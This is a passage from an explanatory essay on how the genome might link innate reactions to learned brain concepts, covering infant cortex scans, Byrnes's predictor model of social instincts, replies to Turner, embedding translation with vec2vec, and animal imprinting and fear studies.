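Finding useful categories in the cortex before a baby has had much time to learn would count against the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In a comparison of scans from six infants, an early study, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, found no region that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects, though adults had several. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) scanned 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months and did find responses specific to faces, reported in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports responses to scenes at two to nine months, before babies can find their own way around.

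The largest of these studies, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), did not include faces. The researchers showed participants three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts, and got usable scans from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. If the brain groups cats together, pictures of two different cats should produce more similar patterns of activity than pictures of a cat and a towel. The two-month-olds' scans showed this kind of grouping, even after the researchers allowed for the pictures' size, colour, elongation and compactness.

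The brain patterns also showed a broader division between animate and inanimate things, which became much clearer with age. The correlation between this division and the patterns was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

O'Doherty and colleagues compared patterns of brain activity between different babies, after aligning their brains and dividing them into 3-millimetre cubes. This comparison could detect a category only if it activated roughly the same cubes in different babies. Some categories were detected, so some of the layout must be shared. The measured overlap was small, however. Averaged over pairs of babies, no correlation in this region exceeded 0.01, compared with a maximum of about 0.07 in adults. Noise in the scans lowers these figures, so we can't tell from them how much of the layout differs from person to person.

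Scalp recordings suggest a later start. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* reports that face responses appeared only after four months, with none in a group of 17 babies aged three to four months. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that such recordings may mainly reflect areas on the side of the brain, which develop later. In their scans, one of these areas showed no reliable pattern at two months.

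### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Under Byrnes's hypothesis, the genome can arrange the connections of the cortex, so maps of the visual field don't contradict the hypothesis. The face area's similar position in different people doesn't contradict it either, if connections determine that position.

Categories at two months are harder to interpret, because babies may learn them in those two months or have some of the necessary structure at birth. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open but lean towards a mixture of the two, partly because two-month-olds see blurry images with poor colour. In favour of learning, artificial networks trained on photographs, including one trained without labels, matched the babies' brain patterns better than an untrained network did. This shows that a system can learn the relevant features from images alone, but not that babies did.

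Even something present at birth could be learned. Arcaro and Livingstone point out that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina refine the visual maps before birth, so the cortex can learn from this activity in the womb. Newborns' preference for faces doesn't show that the cortex has innate knowledge of faces, since an innate circuit outside the cortex could produce it.

The findings on monkeys and readers give the best support for learning from scratch, because in both cases a patch appeared only in individuals who had experience with the relevant thing. This evidence covers a few categories in one part of the cortex. It makes the hypothesis plausible for what people learn to recognize by sight, but is much weaker evidence about the rest of the cortex.

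The evidence on brain regions contradicts Turner's premise that concepts have no fixed location. The region that responds to faces is in much the same place in most people, and so is the region that responds to text. The premise could still hold for individual cells within a region, which these scans can't distinguish.

### Finding a concept by its distances

A reader of Turner's essay, niknoble, suggested that the genome might not need a concept to form in a fixed location. It could encode roughly how similar concepts are to one another and where simple sensations register, such as something hot touching an elbow. The distances between concepts would fix their positions "up to rotation", and the known locations of the sensations would fix the rotation.

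"Distance" here refers to difference in meaning, which need not match distance across the cortex. Imagine a space with one axis for each brain cell. A concept is a point in this space, and its coordinates are the activity of each cell when the person thinks of it. If *x*ᵢ is the point for concept *i* in one brain, then a second brain might represent the same concept at

*y*ᵢ = *R x*ᵢ + *t*

where *R* is a rotation or reflection and *t* is a shift. This changes which cells are active but leaves the distance between any two concepts the same. A circuit that knew *R* and *t* could find the concept of death in the second brain, although nothing about death is in the same cells. But both depend on how that brain happened to learn, so the circuit would have to work them out from the brain itself.

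If the distances between concepts are irregular enough, they can identify the concepts even without any known sensations. Suppose that in one brain, "sister" is 3 units from "cake" and 4 from "death", and "cake" is 5 from "death". A second brain has three unlabelled points, P, Q and R. P is 5 units from Q and 4 from R, and Q is 3 from R. Only P has distances of 4 and 5, as "death" does, so P is "death". This wouldn't work if all three distances were equal, because any point could then be any of the concepts, but a sensation with a known position could show which is which.

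Turner answered niknoble with the case of people born blind and called it decisive. niknoble disagreed, because neuroscientists don't know how the brain's physical layout relates to the computation it carries out. This is a fair reply, since two brains could have the same distances between concepts even if the concepts were in very different places.

### Translating between text models

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether distances are enough to match real sets of learned representations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers (768 in most of the models tested). Each model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, but the lists from two models built on different base networks have nothing visible in common, even for the same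 passage.

The researchers took a million passages and ran them through one model, then ran a different million through another. They never told their program, vec2vec, that any list from the first model corresponded to any list from the second. It had to learn a translation from three main requirements:

1. A second network, trained to spot translated lists, should be unable to tell them from real ones.
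2. Translating a list into the other model's form and back should return roughly the original.
3. Two passages that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

The first requirement makes the two collections match in overall shape, and the third keeps the distances intact. All three matter, and for one pair of models, dropping the second or the third reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

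To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated the list for a new passage and checked whether the closest list in the other model belonged to the same passage. There were usually 8,192 to choose from, so guessing would almost never succeed. These are the results for models built on different base networks:

| Material | Share of passages matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Passages similar to the training text | 82–100% |
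| Tweets (800 to choose from) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Passages similar to the training text, to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |

The first row is good evidence that different networks can learn nearly the same geometry, and that a program can use it to find corresponding points without any labelled pairs. The other rows show that the method is less dependable outside its training material. CLIP's results are particularly relevant to blindness, because blind and sighted people learn from different senses. A text model and one that also learned from images share some geometry, but for several pairs of models it wasn't enough to find the right passage.

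The method also needs a lot of data, and some training runs fail. Cutting one side from a million lists to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. A full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and the researchers picked the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which are simpler and include rotations, so it is closer to what niknoble described.

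### Could a genome run such a procedure?

A genome would first need to store something to match the brain against. Storing 50,000 lists of 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes about 300 million bits, or 5% of the human genome. The other side of that experiment had a million lists, which would fill the whole genome. A compact generator network might greatly reduce the storage needed, so storage is a serious obstacle but may not rule out this kind of matching.

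niknoble's version needs far less. In a space with 768 dimensions, the distances to 769 known points are enough to locate one concept, provided the points are well spread out. That comes to about 6,000 bits, roughly a millionth of the genome. The difficulty is the spread. If a town is 5 miles from each of two villages on a straight road, it could be on either side of the road. Simple sensations may all lie along a few "roads" in the space of concepts, and knowing how debt and death each relate to heat on the elbow wouldn't do much to tell them apart.

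Both versions also need some part of the brain to carry out the search. It would have to receive signals from all the cells that might be involved, collect many examples of their activity, and adjust its connections until the match was good. It would have to do this after the person had learned the concept, and probably again as the concept changed. Neuroscientists haven't identified a circuit that works like this. An experiment in which most runs failed is also a poor model for a process that has to work in most children. Evolution can tolerate some failures, but a mechanism that produced a fear in only one child in five would not explain why nearly everyone has that fear.

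The result weakens Turner's premise that a built-in circuit needs an address fixed before learning. Jha and colleagues have shown that learned representations can contain enough information to find a match, at least in text models trained for similar purposes. The main remaining doubt is whether the brain has the machinery to use that information.

### From a region to a single concept

Without a procedure of this kind, an innate circuit could only target a predictable region. A face patch in a monkey contains hundreds of thousands of cells. Suppose a woman's face area has 300,000 cells, and 1,000 of them respond specifically to her sister. If an inherited nerve fibre connects to 100 cells at random, there is about a 72% chance that it reaches none of those 1,000. If it does reach one, the other 99 or so will respond to other things.

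Connecting the circuit to the whole patch would be more reliable, but the circuit would then respond to faces in general. This would still improve on a detector wired to the eyes, because imagining a face can activate the face area. A reward circuit connected there could respond when a father pictures his baby while they are apart, but it could also respond when he pictures anyone else's face.

There may be no suitable region for the concepts that most interested Turner. The studies of location tested faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written symbols, all of which people can see, hear or touch. They give no reason to expect a patch of cortex that responds to thoughts of death or to the belief that someone is cheating.

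## How could the genome steer learning without reading it?

Suppose a man's acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and it stings. To understand the remark, he needs learned concepts of Rita, politics and how people hint at things. The insult is therefore a pattern of activity in his brain's world model, and nothing about the cells involved marks it as an insult. If the sting comes from an innate circuit, something must connect that circuit to the pattern.

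Byrnes gives this example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post in his series. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols in a thinking system become connected to things in the world. In Byrnes's version, the question is how unlabelled learned concepts become connected to innate reactions.

The genome can't simply wire the right cells to the circuit, because those cells differ from person to person. The brain could learn the connection only if some signal marked the moments when the reaction is appropriate, and an innate circuit would have to produce that signal without understanding politics. Knowing the right region of the cortex wouldn't help much either. A woman who hears from Jun that Xiu finds her cute processes the same kinds of information as she would if Jun had named Fang, but she may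 feel very differently.

The problem is only this hard if the reaction is innate and the concepts are learned. Byrnes thinks the desire for admiration is innate, partly because children crave it from an early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He would also be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. These examples suggest an innate desire, but people could also learn to seek approval early in life and keep the habit even when it doesn't benefit them. Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution, in which case his picture of the cortex would be wrong.

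Byrnes offers a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he posted in 2024 and has since turned into a preprint, last revised in May 2026. The solution combines innate sensory detectors, predictors that learn from innate reactions, control over attention and learning rates, and brief simulations of other people's feelings. He considers the detectors and predictors "rock-solid" and is less sure of the rest.

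### An innate alarm that trains a predictor

Byrnes believes the human brainstem contains a circuit that responds to something like the shape and movement of a skittering spider. These features are a sensory proxy, a simple cue that an innate circuit can detect and that usually accompanies something evolution favoured responding to. The proxy is imperfect, so the circuit may also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it may miss a venomous spider that sits still.

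People also shudder when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them, which a visual detector can't explain. To explain this, Byrnes proposes a "short-term predictor", a small group of cells in the learning system that learns to predict one innate reaction. It receives input from many cells in the world model, and a signal from the steering system shows whether the reaction occurred. The predictor then adjusts its connections to reduce its prediction error.

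In the network of 1,000 units, the engineer had to pick one unit before training and attach an alarm to it. With a predictor, the engineer can connect all 1,000 units to the alarm at a strength of zero and use a simple detector on the inputs to signal when the alarm should sound. The connections from whichever units are active at those times will strengthen. Similarly, the genome has to specify where the predictor is and which reaction it predicts, but not which cells will represent spiders.

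In a simple version, the prediction is the sum of the weights (connection strengths) of all the concepts that are active, and each of those weights then changes by the same amount:

change in weight = learning rate × (actual reaction − prediction)

Suppose a girl sees a spider on its web for the first time. The concepts "spider" and "web" are both active, both weights are 0, and the innate alarm is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If someone says the word "spider" the next day, that concept alone produces a prediction of 0.5, or half the alarm, although there is nothing for the detector to see. Later experiences separate the two concepts:

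| What she sees | Alarm | Prediction | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "web" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider on its web | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An empty web | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A spider on the floor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The word can make her shudder only if the prediction can cause the reaction. Byrnes thinks it can, and calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". In this mode, the steering system treats the prediction as good enough to act on, so a thought can set off a reaction that originally required seeing something.

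Byrnes expects most of these predictors to be in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum and septum. According to Asterisk, there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each for a different reaction, such as getting goosebumps, crying or fleeing. Fruit flies offer some support for the idea of many separate training signals, because they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of their learning centre. This suggests that brains have been able to train several predictors in parallel for a very long time, but it doesn't show that any of them handles insults.

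Simple cues can also build on one another. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with an innate cue for one object making another move. The model uses this cue to learn what hands look like. Then, on the assumption that people tend to look at their hands, it learns which way a face is looking. A learner can thus get from a crude cue to a fairly abstract fact about another person's attention without an innate detector for it.

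### Keeping the wrong concept out

In the spider example, the girl was thinking about the spider when the alarm went off. But the innate detector works independently of the cortex, so it can also set off the alarm when a person is thinking about something else. In Byrnes's example, a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. If "Taylor Swift" is the only active concept, it gains a weight of 0.5 and "spider" gains nothing. The person would feel half the alarm at the next mention of the singer and none at a mention of spiders.

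Byrnes's third ingredient prevents this. The detector triggers a reflex that turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces attention onto what the eyes see. While this lasts, the relevant visual concepts in the cortex have to fit the input from the eyes, so the daydream can't continue. The concept "spider" becomes active, and the predictor learns from that.

The steering system also sets the predictor's learning rate to zero whenever the person isn't attending to what they see. Otherwise, memories would weaken the fear. Suppose the girl lies in bed and remembers the spider. The concept has a weight of 0.75, but the detector detects nothing, so the actual alarm counts as 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight would fall to 0.375, and after six such memories it would be about 0.01. At a rate of zero, remembering the spider can still frighten her but doesn't change the weight.

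Byrnes isn't sure how the brain would do this. He suspects that the chemical acetylcholine helps control attention and perhaps learning rates, and he lists several other possibilities. He also warns against testing the idea by introspection. Attention can shift for a fraction of a second, and people rarely notice the gap because the cortex can retrieve its own activity from half a second earlier. If he is right, feeling that you watched the room throughout a daydream is poor evidence against the idea.

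### Responding to someone else's feelings

Unlike spiders, insults have no characteristic look, so Byrnes's explanation of social reactions starts with detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. He is confident that nearly all animals have something similar, because they behave differently towards their own species, for example when mating or caring for young. He proposes that these detectors all activate one signal in the steering system, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). With the help of a predictor, this signal can also come on when the other person is absent.

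The steering system then needs some indication of what the other person feels. Byrnes's thirteenth post uses the example of a punch in the stomach. Suppose a boy has been punched before, and his predictor for cringing now gives "punch" and "me" a weight of 0.5 each. When he sees someone else get punched, the active concepts are "punch" and "him". "Him" has no weight yet, so the predictor produces 0.5, half of what it produces when the boy himself is punched.

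Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. Unlike empathy in the usual sense, it does not require the boy to imagine himself in the other person's place or wish him well. Byrnes thinks "simulation" may be too strong a word, since the signal could be just a learned association between what the boy sees and a feeling.

An ordinary predictor would quickly stop producing this reaction. The boy's own stomach doesn't hurt, so the actual reaction is 0 and the error is −0.5. Both active weights fall by 0.25, to 0.25 for "punch" and −0.25 for "him". These add up to 0, so he feels nothing the next time he sees that person take a punch. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, without a special mechanism. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*,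 arguing that brains have no trouble learning different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

On his account, variable learning rates preserve the signal. When the boy notices another person, his steering system briefly draws his attention away from his own body's signals. The relevant predictor learns only while he attends to those signals, so it can respond to the other person's pain without being corrected when the boy feels none himself.

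Byrnes uses the example of an employee and his tyrannical boss, Zoe, to explain how the brain could distinguish a person's own feelings from someone else's. The employee has two predictors for tension. The first uses what he sees, and it learns that Zoe's approach usually means a stressful conversation for him. The second uses his concepts of bodily feelings, and it learns the seemingly trivial fact that feeling tense goes with being tense. But when Zoe looks tense, he thinks of tension, and the second predictor responds. The steering system can combine this response with the signal that he is thinking of another person to detect that somebody else is tense.

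If this is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. An employee may realize that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but his steering system can't use that information because it has circuits for tension, pain and warmth, but none for saxophones. Byrnes thinks this limit fits everyday experience. It also means that Byrnes's mechanism has no general way to detect being scammed, one of Turner's examples, although it could respond if the victim sensed the scammer's contempt.

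### Compassion, spite and the wish for admiration

Byrnes combines these ingredients into a circuit for compassion and spite, which he describes as speculative and "oversimplified at best". It depends on a setting in the steering system that runs from friend (positive) to enemy (negative). He draws the circuit as a diagram, but the main idea is roughly

reward = stakes × friendship × the other person's pleasure

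where displeasure counts as negative pleasure. The stakes are how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes links to a brief rise in physiological arousal.

Suppose the reward is the product of three numbers, which are friendship (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy), the stakes, and the other person's feeling. If the stakes are 1 and pain counts as −2, a friend's pain produces a reward of −2, which Byrnes identifies with compassion. An enemy's pain produces +2, which is schadenfreude. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but if the stakes are three times as high with the boss, the boss's displeasure feels three times as bad. Byrnes doesn't think the real relationship is pure multiplication, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

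He argues that the same circuit makes people want others to like and admire them. Eye contact triggers the circuit strongly, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The same is true of someone who walks up and says hello. The circuit therefore tends to be most active in a person when someone else's feelings are about them. Over time, people learn to want others to feel pleased when thinking about them, as well as wanting others to be pleased in general.

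The circuit can explain Rita's insult if the man regards her as a friend and senses her displeasure while she is thinking about him. The insult is harder to explain if Rita enjoys it, because her pleasure should then feel good to him unless the insult has already turned her into an enemy. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the friend-or-enemy setting, most of which Byrnes leaves to other innate circuits that he hasn't worked out. He suggests that people come to count as friends partly when good things happen around them, such as when they share food with someone who is hungry.

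There is little evidence for this circuit. Byrnes used to think that a person's admiration feels good to the extent that one admires that person in return. He now thinks how good it feels depends on the stakes, because this seems to fit everyday experience better. He hasn't checked the theory's implication that people who react weakly to most social cues but strongly to eye contact, as he expects of some extraverts, will care more about status relative to compassion.

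Animal experiments don't settle the question either. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. A compassion circuit would produce this behavior, but Byrnes notes that the rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence on whether rats go out of their way to spite rats they hate. A more direct test would be to find an innate detector for faces or voices and trace which cells it sends signals to, since the cells carrying the proposed "thinking of a conspecific" signal should be among them. Byrnes has developed the theory further, for example in *Social drives 1* (2025), which discusses compassion under the name "Sympathy Reward".

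### Four replies to Turner

Other researchers proposed mechanisms in reply to Turner's essay. Some of these mechanisms, if correct, would refute his claim that the genome can't directly specify a detector for a learned concept. Others describe the indirect influence that he already accepts.

| Proposal | What the genome must encode | How it would fail | Would it refute Turner? |
|---|---|---|---|
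| Jacob Cannell: match a simple proxy to a learned circuit | A rough detector, a way to train a learned one, and a period for doing so | The proxy picks out the wrong thing early in life | No, it is indirect |
| Jan Kulveit: bind concepts through bodily signals | Circuits that regulate the body, their preferred states, and their links to the cortex | Very different thoughts go with the same bodily state | Mostly no |
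| Leo Gao: specify a concept by examples | Rough examples or constraints, and a way to search the brain for a match | Another concept fits just as well | Yes, for any concept it finds |
| Vanessa Kosoy: give the brain a coarse world model | A few basic categories, and a requirement that learning refine them | The concept doesn't fall under any basic category | Yes, for the basic categories |

Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, argued that evolution must have solved the problem repeatedly, because new learning circuits always had to work with older innate ones. In his proposed mechanism, a simple innate detector trains a learned one, which gradually replaces it. This resembles Byrnes's predictor, and the two largely agreed when they discussed it. Cannell's main example is imprinting, in which a chick learns to follow its parent but can attach itself to a human or a glider if it sees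 that first.

The replacement is only worthwhile if the learned detector becomes better than the one that trained it. Suppose an innate cat detector responds to 80% of cats and 20% of other things. If a fifth of what an animal sees is cats, then out of 1,000 sightings the detector responds to 160 cats and 160 other things, so half its responses are wrong. But a slow learner with a separate concept for each kind of thing would come to predict the detector's response with a probability of about 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else. A circuit that responded only to predictions above 0.5 would recognize every cat and nothing else.

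This works because the detector's mistakes are spread evenly over many kinds of things. If the detector also responded to 80% of foxes, the learner would come to treat foxes as cats, and further training wouldn't help. The cortex must also have a concept of cats distinct from its other concepts. Cannell similarly suggested that the cortex's own model of the world must help separate the target from everything else.

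Cannell extends the method to more complicated feelings. Jealousy, for example, might develop in two steps. Innate cues first attach a person's desire to a particular individual, and then signs of attraction such as gazes, smiles and laughter help pick out the thought that this individual is attracted to someone else. Turner was sceptical that such methods reach learned concepts reliably. He wrote that he got stuck whenever he tried to think of a proxy for being cheated that could explain why people care so consistently about punishing cheats. Cannell claimed only that the matching works reasonably well in a normal early environment.

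After enough training, a spider predictor may respond to thoughts of spiders almost as well as the innate detector that Turner ruled out. But the genome specifies only the proxy and the learning process, and the individual's experience determines which concept the predictor responds to. Cannell's proposal is therefore consistent with the narrow claim, but if his longer chains work, the claim matters much less.

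Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thought Turner's starting point was wrong. Long before the cortex existed, evolution had built circuits that kept the body fed and away from danger. He argued that evolution connected the newer parts of the brain to these circuits through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals along with sights and sounds, so as its concepts form, they become linked to the older circuits.

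His proposal uses predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and can act to make a prediction come true. The genome might fix the prediction "not hungry". When the animal is hungry, it acts until the prediction is true again, and learns about food along the way. The genome doesn't need to specify a concept of bread, because a circuit that monitors the body can detect that eating bread has reduced hunger.

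Kulveit says anyone can check the link by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing that the body responds. This response shows that learned thoughts can reach old circuits, but a predictor of Byrnes's kind would also produce it. Turner conceded that his essay should have said more about the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. Bodily signals also seem too coarse for some of Turner's examples. Thinking about a debt or an exam might tighten the stomach in the same way, and it isn't obvious that a sunk cost produces any particular bodily state. Kulveit was unsure whether to call his mechanism direct or indirect.

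Gao, an AI researcher, suggested finding the cells for "tree" by their response to a few stored examples. The examples only need to rule out the alternatives. If ten examples all show trees in leaf, the cells for "leaf" may respond as strongly as those for "tree". An eleventh example showing a bare tree would separate the two.

The method resembles a predictor, except that the genome supplies the examples. With a predictor, the innate detector picks examples from the individual's own experience, so they are already in the form that brain uses. A genome that stored its own examples would need some way to present them to the brain, and Gao didn't propose a specific one. He called the tree example a dumb illustration and said he didn't expect it to be literally true.

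Gao thought the genome could find even the concept of death by its relations to other things. Death follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. People's concepts needn't be identical, so it wouldn't matter if one person believed in ghosts and another didn't. Turner replied that many of these concepts are also inaccessible to the genome, so the method might have to solve the same problem several times before it found death. A coma would also meet all three conditions. Another critic pointed out that people often have to tell children that death is bad, which would be surprising if an innate circuit reacted to the concept as soon as they learned it. Gao conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears instead.

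If the brain used Gao's method, Turner would be wrong about the concepts the method found, because an inherited process would locate them in the world model and connect them to a reaction. So far, this is only an argument that such a process is possible.

Kosoy proposed that the world model isn't entirely learned. The genome would provide a coarse model with a few basic categories, such as "other humans", and everything the person learned would have to be a more detailed version of it. In simplified notation, let *s* be a state of the detailed model and *c*(*s*) the coarse state it belongs to. The innate reward depends only on the coarse state:

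reward = *R*(*c*(*s*))

For example, the detailed state might be "my sister is crying in the kitchen" and the coarse one "a human nearby is in distress". The genome can assign a reward to the coarse state without referring to sisters or kitchens. It can't assign a different reward to the sister's distress unless the coarse model distinguishes her from other people.

Kosoy's idea contradicts the hypothesis that the whole cortex learns from scratch. Two-month-olds' brains distinguish animate from inanimate things. The coarse model might contain that sort of distinction, though babies could also have learned it. The idea is mainly mathematical, and Kosoy said that it leaves open the conditions under which such an agent could learn successfully. If she is right, Turner's argument fails for categories as broad as "other humans" but still applies to concepts that exist only in the detailed model.

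### When the concept changes

The link has to be updated after it forms, because people keep learning. Suppose 100 cells represent a child's mother when an innate reaction first becomes attached to her, and each year other cells replace 10% of the original ones that remain. If the predictor's connections never change, its response falls to 59% of the original after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. The 10% rate is invented, but any steady drift would eventually break a fixed link.

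A predictor that keeps learning can follow the concept to its new cells, but only while something still supplies the right training signal. This makes it hard to explain how a parent's love lasts. If a detector for baby-like faces first made a father fond of his son, it will respond less and less as the boy grows up. A predictor that learned only from this detector would eventually predict nothing when the father saw his teenage son. Freezing the predictor would preserve its response to the baby, but would not extend that response to the teenager.

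Defer-to-predictor mode would delay the loss, at least in the simple model used here. While the prediction itself causes the reaction, the two match, so the error is zero and the weights stay the same. But new cells also gain no weight, so the link still weakens if the concept moves to them. The father may need other sources of reward to take over, such as his son's company and admiration. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting could help, since it depends on how father and son get along and not on what the son looks like.

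Some changes in understanding leave existing concepts in place. One commenter suggested that a child who learns that animals are made of cells adds new concepts alongside the old ones, so a link to the old concept of a dog can survive. Under Kosoy's proposal, the link must survive, because any more detailed model must still correspond to the same coarse categories. The other mechanisms don't guarantee this and depend on concepts changing slowly enough for learning to keep up.

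## What do imprinting, early fears and sibling aversion show?

A newly hatched gosling has an innate tendency to follow its mother, but it has to learn what she looks like. In several other behaviours, too, an innate response becomes linked to something the individual has learned. Researchers have studied some of them closely enough to check whether a sensory proxy can make this link, as Byrnes and Cannell suppose, or whether the genome must have a way to locate an abstract concept.

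### Following whatever looks like a mother

Goslings imprint on a conspicuous object that they see about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it around. In nature this is nearly always their mother. But some goslings followed Konrad Lorenz, the biologist who made imprinting famous in the 1930s, and *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* mentions others that followed boots and boxes. The innate part of imprinting therefore can't include a detailed picture of a goose.

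Byrnes explains imprinting with one of his predictors. During the critical period, a crude detector in the optic tectum (the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus) responds to anything vaguely mother-like, and its signal trains the predictor to recognize whatever the gosling is looking at. Then the learning rate drops permanently to zero. After that, the steering system rewards the gosling for staying near anything the predictor recognizes, even if it is a boot. Byrnes says he hasn't read the literature deeply, so his account is a design that could work, not a finding about goslings' brains. Permanent freezing suits imprinting because an adult goose looks much the same from month to month. It would be a poor way to maintain a father's love for his son, whose appearance changes as he grows.

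In chicks, the crude detector seems to respond to an animal's head and neck, even if the animal isn't a hen. In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn hatched chicks in the dark and later let them choose between a stuffed hen and other objects. The chicks preferred the hen, although they had never seen one. They lost this preference when the experimenters cut up the hen and jumbled the pieces, but not if the head and neck stayed intact. A stuffed polecat attracted them about as much as the hen did. A head and neck is a good proxy for a mother only because wild chicks rarely see another kind of animal before they see a hen.

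Horn's group also found that damage to one part of the forebrain eliminated chicks' learned preference for an object they had imprinted on, but left their preference for hens intact. This suggests that the innate preference and the learning depend on different parts of the brain.

Johnson and John Morton proposed a similar division for human faces in 1991. Their main evidence came from newborns. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu had moved a head-shaped board slowly past 40 babies, whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the board when its features formed a face than when they were jumbled. Johnson and Morton attributed this to an innate system, mostly outside the cortex, that turns a baby towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. In their account, a second system in the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at. If the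 cortex takes over, that would also explain why babies stop tracking face-like patterns this way after a month or two.

Later experiments suggest that the innate cue may be even simpler. Newborns also prefer some patterns that look nothing like a face, as long as more of the elements are in the upper half. The monkeys that Arcaro and Livingstone's team raised without faces looked mostly at hands when given the choice. This counts against a lasting innate preference for faces, but not against one that fades early if the baby sees no faces.

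### What does "innate" explain?

In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman criticized Lorenz for calling behaviour innate whenever an animal showed it without an opportunity to learn it. One of his examples was pecking, which chicks do soon after hatching. Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos through openings in the shell and reported that the heartbeat moves the embryo's head up and down from about the third day. Later the embryo nods when something touches it, opens and closes its beak as it nods, and swallows the fluid that gets in. Lehrman suggested that pecking might develop from these movements. If so, calling pecking innate means that chicks don't learn it by practising on grain, but doesn't explain how it develops.

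Later work has not supported Kuo's explanation of pecking. In the 1960s, Viktor Hamburger and his colleagues showed that a chick embryo's legs keep moving after surgery has cut off their sensory input, so early movements need not be responses to stimulation. But Gilbert Gottlieb found a clearer case of the kind Lehrman had in mind. Mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator prefer a mother mallard's call to a chicken's. When Gottlieb silenced ducklings inside the egg and kept them from hearing others, they no longer reliably preferred the mallard's call. This seemingly innate preference therefore depends partly on ducklings hearing the sounds they make themselves.

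Lorenz replied in 1965 that the important question was where an animal's information about its environment comes from. A chick that has never encountered grain pecks at small objects on the ground. If nothing in its own life could have taught it that pecking gets food, natural selection must have supplied the information.

Lehrman was asking how a behaviour develops, and Lorenz why it suits the environment, so both could be right. A circuit can need ordinary activity to develop without learning its content from that activity. For example, Johnson and Horn's chicks developed the preference for hens only if they had been handled or had moved around, which taught them nothing about what hens look like. The ducklings are a borderline case, since they heard sounds related to the call they came to prefer. Criticisms like Lehrman's were part of the reason Turner lowered his estimate in 2022. They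 show that the absence of obvious learning is weak evidence that the genome reaches a concept, but they don't show that it can't.

### Is the fear of snakes innate?

Evolutionary psychologists once commonly thought that people have a built-in fear of snakes and spiders. In the 1980s Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that most laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys were not afraid of snakes, whereas monkeys from the wild were. The laboratory monkeys quickly became afraid after watching a wild-born monkey react to a snake. Cook and Mineka then edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version learned to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not learn to fear flowers.

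So these monkeys had to learn the fear, but they learned it much more readily for snakes. One explanation is that an innate detector for snake-like shapes attracts attention without causing fear. If someone screams while a child is staring at a snake, the child will connect the scream with the snake rather than the grass around it. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache found that young children and adults pick out a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. They also found that babies showed no sign of fearing films of snakes, but looked at them longer while hearing a frightened voice than a happy one.

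Attention alone doesn't easily explain why the monkeys failed to learn to fear flowers, because the flowers were the only thing in that videotape that the other monkey could have been afraid of. The brain may also learn faster when a fright accompanies a snake-like shape. Some evidence also suggests an innate reaction beyond attention. In 2017 Stefanie Hoehl and her colleagues reported that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at pictures of flowers, and more at snakes than at fish. But wider pupils are a sign of arousal, which could be interest as easily as fear.

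The difference matters for Byrnes's predictor, which needs an alarm to learn from. If the innate detector only directs attention, the alarm must come from something else, such as a parent's scream or a bite. In either case, the genome needs to specify only a shape for the detector to respond to.

### Rats that suddenly want salt

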